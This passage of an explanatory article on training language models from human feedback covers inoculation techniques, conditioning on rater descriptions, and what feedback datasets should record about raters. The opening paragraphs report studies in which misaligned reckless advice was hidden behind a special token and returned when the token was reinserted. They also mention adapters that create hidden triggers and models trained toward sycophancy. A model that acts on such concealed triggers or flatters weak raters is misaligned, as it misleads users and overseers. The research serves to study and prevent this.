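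The researchers replace the instruction with a new token that users can't type. They first teach the model what the token means, using matched answers with and without the unwanted trait, and remove the token before release. In a test with reckless advice on extreme sports, typing the English instruction made 32% of Qwen's answers to unrelated questions misaligned after stratified inoculation, compared with 0.1% after training with the token. The reckless behaviour returned when the researchers put the token back, so the method had hidden the behaviour without erasing it. The method failed on sycophancy and harassment.

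Riché and colleagues replace the prompt with an inoculation adapter, a small set of extra weights that produces the unwanted trait. They keep the adapter fixed while the model trains and remove it before release. This works even for traits that no prompt can produce, such as writing in a cipher the model doesn't know yet. The basic version created fewer and weaker hidden triggers than a prompt, but the model tended to retain less of the wanted trait.

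### From weak feedback to feedback the model never received

Inoculation succeeds if the model's ordinary behaviour stays roughly the same. Evaluation-conditioned training also requires the model to behave as an unfamiliar, better evaluator would want. For this to work with human feedback, the descriptions of the rating conditions have to vary. If every example said that the rater had three minutes, that sentence wouldn't help the model learn how time affects judgements. With limits of one, three and ten minutes, the model could learn that raters with more time reward different answers, and might extrapolate to a limit of 30 minutes.

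The feedback collected under each time limit would have to cover the same mix of subjects, because Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's models did badly on unfamiliar combinations of criterion and prompt.

The model must also have learned what the description means. Tan and colleagues tested this by teaching Qwen2.5-7B to speak German when the prompt said "You are Alice" and Spanish when it said "You are Bob". They then trained it on German answers under the Alice prompt, and it still spoke Spanish as Bob. Without the first stage, the same training made it speak German as Bob too, so the Alice prompt worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned to associate Alice with German. A similar experiment with capital letters gave a weaker result.

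Even a model that understands a description might not act on it. Harris and colleagues discuss whether a model might treat the label as a clue to which real evaluator is scoring it. If a hurried contractor has scored every answer, the model might expect a contractor to score the next one too, even if the prompt describes a pharmacist. They think a model will probably take the label at face value to some extent, because the label reduces its uncertainty about the evaluation, but they accept that this might not happen. Their experiments provide little evidence about this problem because they involved no real evaluators whose habits the model could learn.

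### Would a true description of a rater work?

None of these experiments described the real circumstances of human raters. An inoculation prompt names or directly requests the unwanted behaviour, while a sentence about a rater's time and training leaves the model to infer what mistakes such a person might make. The formula from Wichers and colleagues shows why this could matter. Suppose that the untrained model gives a confident single figure for the lisinopril dose 30% of the time, that training on hurried laypeople's judgements would raise this to 90%, and that $k$ is 1.

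| Sentence in the training prompt | Confident answers with that sentence, before training | Confident answers without it, after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 90% |
| "The rater had three minutes and no medical training." | 35% | 85% |
| "Give one confident figure and leave out the warnings." | 80% | 40% |

The percentages are invented, but they fit Tan and colleagues' finding that a prompt had to mention the flaws in insecure code to prevent broad misbehaviour. To inoculate a model, a developer might therefore have to describe both the circumstances of hurried raters and the mistakes they tend to make. The developer would need to know those mistakes in advance, which Wichers and colleagues list as a limitation of their method.

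A model could still learn what a plain description implies if the description's details varied during training. In the addition test, a label such as "Suggestibility Level = 50%" contained no instruction, but in six of the nine runs the model learned from the rewards what the label implied. Stating the raters' time limit might work the same way if the limit changed what they rewarded often enough for the model to learn the connection. The effect would probably be smaller than in the addition test, where the label changed the reward by a fixed formula.

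Training a model on descriptions of raters could also make it react to similar remarks from users. A user who writes "I only have three minutes" might receive the kind of answer that hurried raters preferred, because the remark resembles the description used in training. ChatGPT's goblin habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality, which suggests that the behaviour might also appear without any such cue. A developer would need to test the model with descriptions of weak feedback, with similar remarks from users, and with neither.

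Researchers could directly test whether a language model can extrapolate to feedback it never received. They would collect judgements of the same answers from four groups of raters, with time limits of one, three, ten and 30 minutes. They would train one model on the first three groups' judgements with correct descriptions of the time limits, and a second model on the same judgements with the descriptions shuffled. They would then tell both models that the rater has 30 minutes and ask the 30-minute group to judge the new answers. If the first model did better with these raters than the second, and better than it did when the prompt described a ten-minute limit, that would be evidence of extrapolation.

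Success would still depend on what the model has learned. If it has learned from medical texts that kidney function affects the dose of lisinopril, it could start mentioning kidney function when the prompt describes a pharmacist. Otherwise, it can only imitate the way a pharmacist writes, which could make a wrong dose more convincing.

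## What should a feedback dataset record?

A developer can tell a model that a rater had three minutes, or that a nurse asked the question, only if that information is attached to each label. Most published advice on documenting data is about describing whole datasets, which serves a different purpose.

### Describing a dataset and describing a judgement

Suppose a dataset's description states that pharmacists supplied 30% of the labels on drug questions and laypeople the other 70%, and that the more cautious answer won 41% of the comparisons. The description fits a case where pharmacists picked the cautious answer 90% of the time and laypeople 20% ($0.3 \times 90 + 0.7 \times 20 = 41$), but it also fits one where both groups picked it 41% of the time. Adding the description to every training example wouldn't help a reward model, because the description would be the same each time. A column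 marking each label "pharmacist" or "layperson" would distinguish the two cases.

A description can be a useful input to a reward model if a developer merges several datasets, because it then varies between examples. Raters for one dataset might have put safety first, while raters for another put helpfulness first. But the datasets probably also differ in their prompts, their raters and the models that wrote the responses, so the reward model could attribute a difference to the instructions when something else caused it.

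A feedback dataset still needs to describe how the feedback was collected and who gave it. A column that contains only "instructions, version 4" is useless to anyone who can't look up version 4, and a hospital choosing between datasets needs to know who the raters were before it trains a model.

### Datasheets, data statements and CrowdWorkSheets

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposes that a dataset's creators answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected it and which uses to avoid. The format follows electronics, where every component has a datasheet listing its operating characteristics and test results. One question covers who took part in the collection, such as students or crowdworkers, and how much they earned. No question specifically covers the raters' instructions or disagreements, although a thorough creator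 could describe the instructions under collection procedures and the disagreements under sources of noise.

*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) proposed a format for documenting language data. The format's third version, in Tech Policy Lab's *Data Statements Guide III* (2024), has a section on annotators that covers their age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status, languages and relevant training. The section includes both the people who wrote the annotation guidelines and those who followed them. If an AI system produced the labels, the dataset's creators should describe the people behind that system's training data as far as they can.

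The closest fit for human feedback is CrowdWorkSheets, which Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), in *CrowdWorkSheets*, designed for crowdsourced labels.

| Subject | Datasheets | Data statements | CrowdWorkSheets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | Who took part | Demographics, languages and relevant training | How the team chose them, and which perspectives it sought or screened out |
| Pay | How much they earned | How the team set rates, in some templates | How much they earned, and any pay standard the team considered |
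| Instructions | No specific question | Background of the people who wrote the guidelines | The exact text, and how the team chose and checked the wording |
| Disagreement | No specific question | Agreement scores, in some templates | Patterns and sources of disagreement, and how individual answers became final labels |

Díaz and colleagues also give a reason to record annotators' expertise even when a task looks objective. In a study they cite, medical experts were more likely than other people to mark a sentence as stating a medical relation when it didn't, because they already knew the relation was true.

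Good documentation of annotators' demographics conflicts with using those facts as inputs to a reward model. Tech Policy Lab advises reporting demographics for the whole dataset, not for each annotator, to protect people's privacy. Díaz and colleagues describe a hypothetical project in which raters judge 20,000 tweets for toxicity and the team takes steps to prevent anyone from linking the answers to the raters' demographic details. A reward model trained on that data couldn't use those details.

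### Do dataset creators fill them in?

Popular datasets tend to have complete documentation, but most others don't. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) examined 7,433 dataset cards, which describe datasets on the sharing platform Hugging Face. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86.0% had cards with all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9% of datasets with no downloads. Popularity may encourage people to write documentation, or documentation may attract users, and the correlation doesn't show which.

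A dataset card can have every section and still omit information about the raters. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found information about annotators in only 12% of dataset cards. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019) found no mention of pay in the research papers it sampled that used crowdworkers. Both studies cover machine-learning data in general, so the figures for preference datasets could be different.

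Platform design seems to affect what dataset creators document. According to *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025), information was much more common where a repository had a dedicated field for it. Details of ethical review were almost completely absent. The study didn't test this explanation experimentally, but it is plausible, and a platform could test it with little effort by adding a field for rater instructions.

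Less is known about whether anyone acts on these documents. Gebru and colleagues report that Microsoft, Google and IBM began piloting datasheets inside product teams, and that teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when these were grouped together. The pilots show some early adoption, but not that any team rejected a dataset or trained a model differently after reading a datasheet.

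### What public feedback datasets keep

Anthropic's 2022 preference data contains little beyond the conversations and the raters' choices. Other public datasets record much more, though each has different strengths. The table gives an example for each kind of context.

| Context | Example of a public dataset that has it | Anthropic's 2022 preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Rater identity | PRISM: a pseudonymous ID linked to a detailed profile | No |
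| Expertise | MultiPref: expert or crowdworker | No |
| Time taken | MultiPref: total time on the task | No |
| Instruction version | PRISM: no guidelines on what makes a good response, for any rater | Only whether the rater was judging helpfulness or harm |
| Intended user | Reasonable Preference Reversal: a scenario, written by a language model | No |
| Severity | PKU-SafeRLHF: from minor to severe | No |
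| Written reasons | MultiPref: raters had to justify their choices | No |

PRISM has the most information about the raters. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 participants first completed a survey about their background, their familiarity with language models and how they wanted the models to behave. The researchers gave participants no definition of a good response because the goal was to collect a range of opinions. This makes PRISM better suited to studying how people differ than to teaching a model one company's policy.

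A researcher can't assemble a complete record by combining these datasets. Their raters and prompts differ, so nobody can tell from MultiPref's rating times whether a PKU-SafeRLHF rater hurried over a severe case.

### What companies disclose

Companies release far less about the feedback behind their commercial models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators. Three of these concern data that people produced for training: its main sources, the instructions the developer gave, and the workers' pay, location and legal protections. They belong to a group of 12 on data acquisition, where the average score was 31%. IBM satisfied all 12, while Midjourney, Mistral and xAI satisfied none. OpenAI scored 8%, or one indicator, so it satisfied at most one of the three on human data.

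The average score on the whole index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Part of the fall may reflect stricter indicators, since Wan and colleagues rewrote most of them. But companies also became less willing to take part. Only 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

The European Union has made some disclosure compulsory. Under its AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, using a template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summary has to cover every stage of training, including alignment, and human feedback could appear in three places:

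| Part of the template | Feedback it covers | What the provider must give |
|---|---|---|
| User data | Data from people's interactions with the provider's models and services | Yes or no for each, the type of data, and a general description of the services |
| Synthetic data | AI feedback used in reinforcement learning | Yes or no, the type of data, and information about the models that produced it |
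| Other sources | Datasets labelled by people the provider commissioned, and human data from reinforcement learning | Yes or no, and a narrative description |

The last category also includes offline sources and digitised media, so readers can't tell from a "yes" alone whether a provider used raters. The provider should disclose this in the narrative, but it could comply fully with a short paragraph, because the template doesn't require details of the raters' expertise, instructions, time limits or pay. The Commission designed the summary mainly to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, and it had to protect trade secrets.

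Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched extensively for public summaries of training content and had found five by 12 January 2026, none of them from a major provider (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). The Commission could not enforce the rule until 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027. The January count is therefore a poor guide to how many providers will eventually comply.

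### A full record of one judgement

Public summaries could never be detailed enough for conditioning, but developers can keep a fuller record internally. The table below shows one for the lisinopril comparison, with invented values. The rating software logs the fields marked "automatic", the person judging has to supply those marked "rater", and the people running the project set those marked "designer" in advance.

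| Field | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and both responses | The question about the dose, the short answer and the longer one | Automatic |
| Position on screen | Short answer on the left | Automatic |
| Rater code | R-0417 | Automatic |
| Time until the choice | 2 minutes 10 seconds | Automatic |
| Time spent on other fields | 35 seconds | Automatic |
| Reached the end of each response | Short answer yes, longer answer no | Automatic |
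| Earlier judgement of the same pair | None | Automatic |
| Time limit | 3 minutes | Designer |
| Instruction version | Version 4, "pick the safer answer" | Designer |
| Intended user | Adult patient with a prescription | Designer |
| Severity of a wrong answer | High, possibly irreversible | Designer |
| Relevant training | None | Rater, once at sign-up |
| Choice and strength | Short answer, slightly better | Rater |
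| Able to check the facts | No | Rater |
| Written reason | "Gives a clear figure" | Rater, on a sample of tasks |

This record, unlike a standard triple, shows a developer that the rater was supposed to pick the safer answer but couldn't check the dose and didn't read as far as the warning. The label is still some evidence that the short answer is clearer, but it is poor evidence that the answer is safer, so the developer could exclude the label from safety training or send the pair to a pharmacist.

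The designer sets the severity grade because the rater may not know how dangerous a mistake would be. For a medical prompt, someone with medical knowledge has to set it, and it should apply to the intended user in the record.

Some of these fields are useful as model inputs and others only for analysis. A developer can give a model the instruction version, the time limit and the intended user during training, then choose suitable values for them when the model is in use. The rater code has no suitable value then, because no rater is present, but it helps the developer estimate reliability and find repeated judgements.

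Software can collect most of this record. It records details such as an answer's position on the screen more accurately than a person would, and entering that position by hand 30,000 times wouldn't prompt useful reflection. Gebru and colleagues warn against automating datasheets because they want creators to think about their choices while writing, but that argument doesn't apply to such details.

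### Privacy, time and other costs

A few ordinary facts can be enough to re-identify a rater. Six age bands, three gender categories, five levels of education and 50 regions make 4,500 combinations. If each of 1,500 raters were equally likely to fall into any combination, about 72% would be alone in theirs. Real populations cluster, so the share would be lower, but anyone who knew those four facts about a rater could often find that person's answers. Removing the region leaves 90 combinations, with an average of about 17 raters in each. A rater code adds to the risk because it links everything a person wrote, including reasons for their ratings that may mention a job or an illness.

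A developer can reduce the danger by keeping individual records internal and publishing only totals, or by replacing a job title with "relevant training: yes". Díaz and colleagues also include questions about whether raters knew how the developer would share their data and whether they can withdraw it later.

The software that measures decision times for research can also help an employer discipline slow workers. Díaz and colleagues cite a survey in which 94% of crowdworkers had had work rejected or gone unpaid for it. Raters with that experience have good reason not to admit that they can't check a dose. If fast workers get more tasks, raters will hurry, and if the employer rejects very fast answers, they may leave the page open before submitting. The recorded times would then reflect the raters' response to the rule more than the difficulty of the choice. Developers could keep these fields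 away from the people who decide on pay, and tell raters that they have done so.

Recording more about each judgement slows the work. At three minutes each, 10,000 judgements take 500 hours. Asking raters for a written reason that takes 30 seconds raises this to 583 hours, but asking for it on a random tenth of tasks raises it only to 508. Raters paid a fixed rate per task would earn 14% less per hour if every task took 30 seconds longer, unless the employer raised the rate.

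Raters' reports about themselves can be unreliable. Participants in Wu's experiment often justified an answer they hadn't chosen, so a written reason may not reveal why the rater made the choice. Raters may also exaggerate their expertise, because specialists often earn more. An employer can check a qualification once at sign-up, which is easier than checking a rater's confidence on every task. The "able to check the facts" field can identify raters who know they are guessing, but not those who are confidently wrong.

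Recording many fields leaves few judgements for each combination of values. Three levels of expertise, three time limits, four sets of instructions, four types of user and three grades of severity make 432 combinations. A dataset of 30,000 judgements would average 69 per combination, or between three and four per subject if it covered 20 subjects. A model doesn't have to learn each combination separately, because what it learns about nurses under one time limit may carry over to another. But logging more fields doesn't fill in missing combinations, which were the problem Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found. It would be better to vary two or three fields deliberately, for example by randomly assigning the intended user and the time limit to each prompt. Random assignment also prevents a field from becoming a proxy for the question's subject.

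### What to record first

The order below is a judgement, because researchers have mostly tested these fields separately and on different data. Context that can reverse a label and is easy to keep comes first.

1. **Instruction version and time limit, with the full instructions archived.** The designer already knows both, and they reveal nothing about any individual. Without the instruction, a developer can't tell whether a click in Anthropic's red-teaming task meant "better" or "worse".
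2. **Intended user and severity.** Nobody can reliably reconstruct these later from the prompt. Setting them takes some work, but the designer can do it once per prompt instead of once per rater.
3. **A rater code and every individual vote.** These make it possible to estimate reliability, study disagreement and use repeated items to check consistency. The code should be random and specific to the project, so that nobody can use it to follow a worker from one employer to another.
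4. **Relevant training and whether the rater could check the facts.** Both bear directly on errors like the wrong dose. They rank below the first three because they depend partly on honest answers.
5. **Decision time.** Software can log it at almost no cost, but a fast answer may come from certainty or from hurry, and the record could harm workers. It is worth keeping only alongside the time limit.
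6. **Written reasons, on a sample.** They can expose misunderstood instructions, even if they are unreliable as explanations of individual choices.
7. **Demographic details.** They carry the greatest privacy risk, and Orlikowski and colleagues found that they barely helped to predict the ratings of new people.

The priority of each detail depends on the raters' role. If a developer wants them to represent the public, demographic details become a high priority, because without them nobody can check whom the raters represent. Totals for the whole dataset would be enough for that check. The developer would need to link demographics to individual votes only to compare how groups voted or to give each group a set share of the decision.
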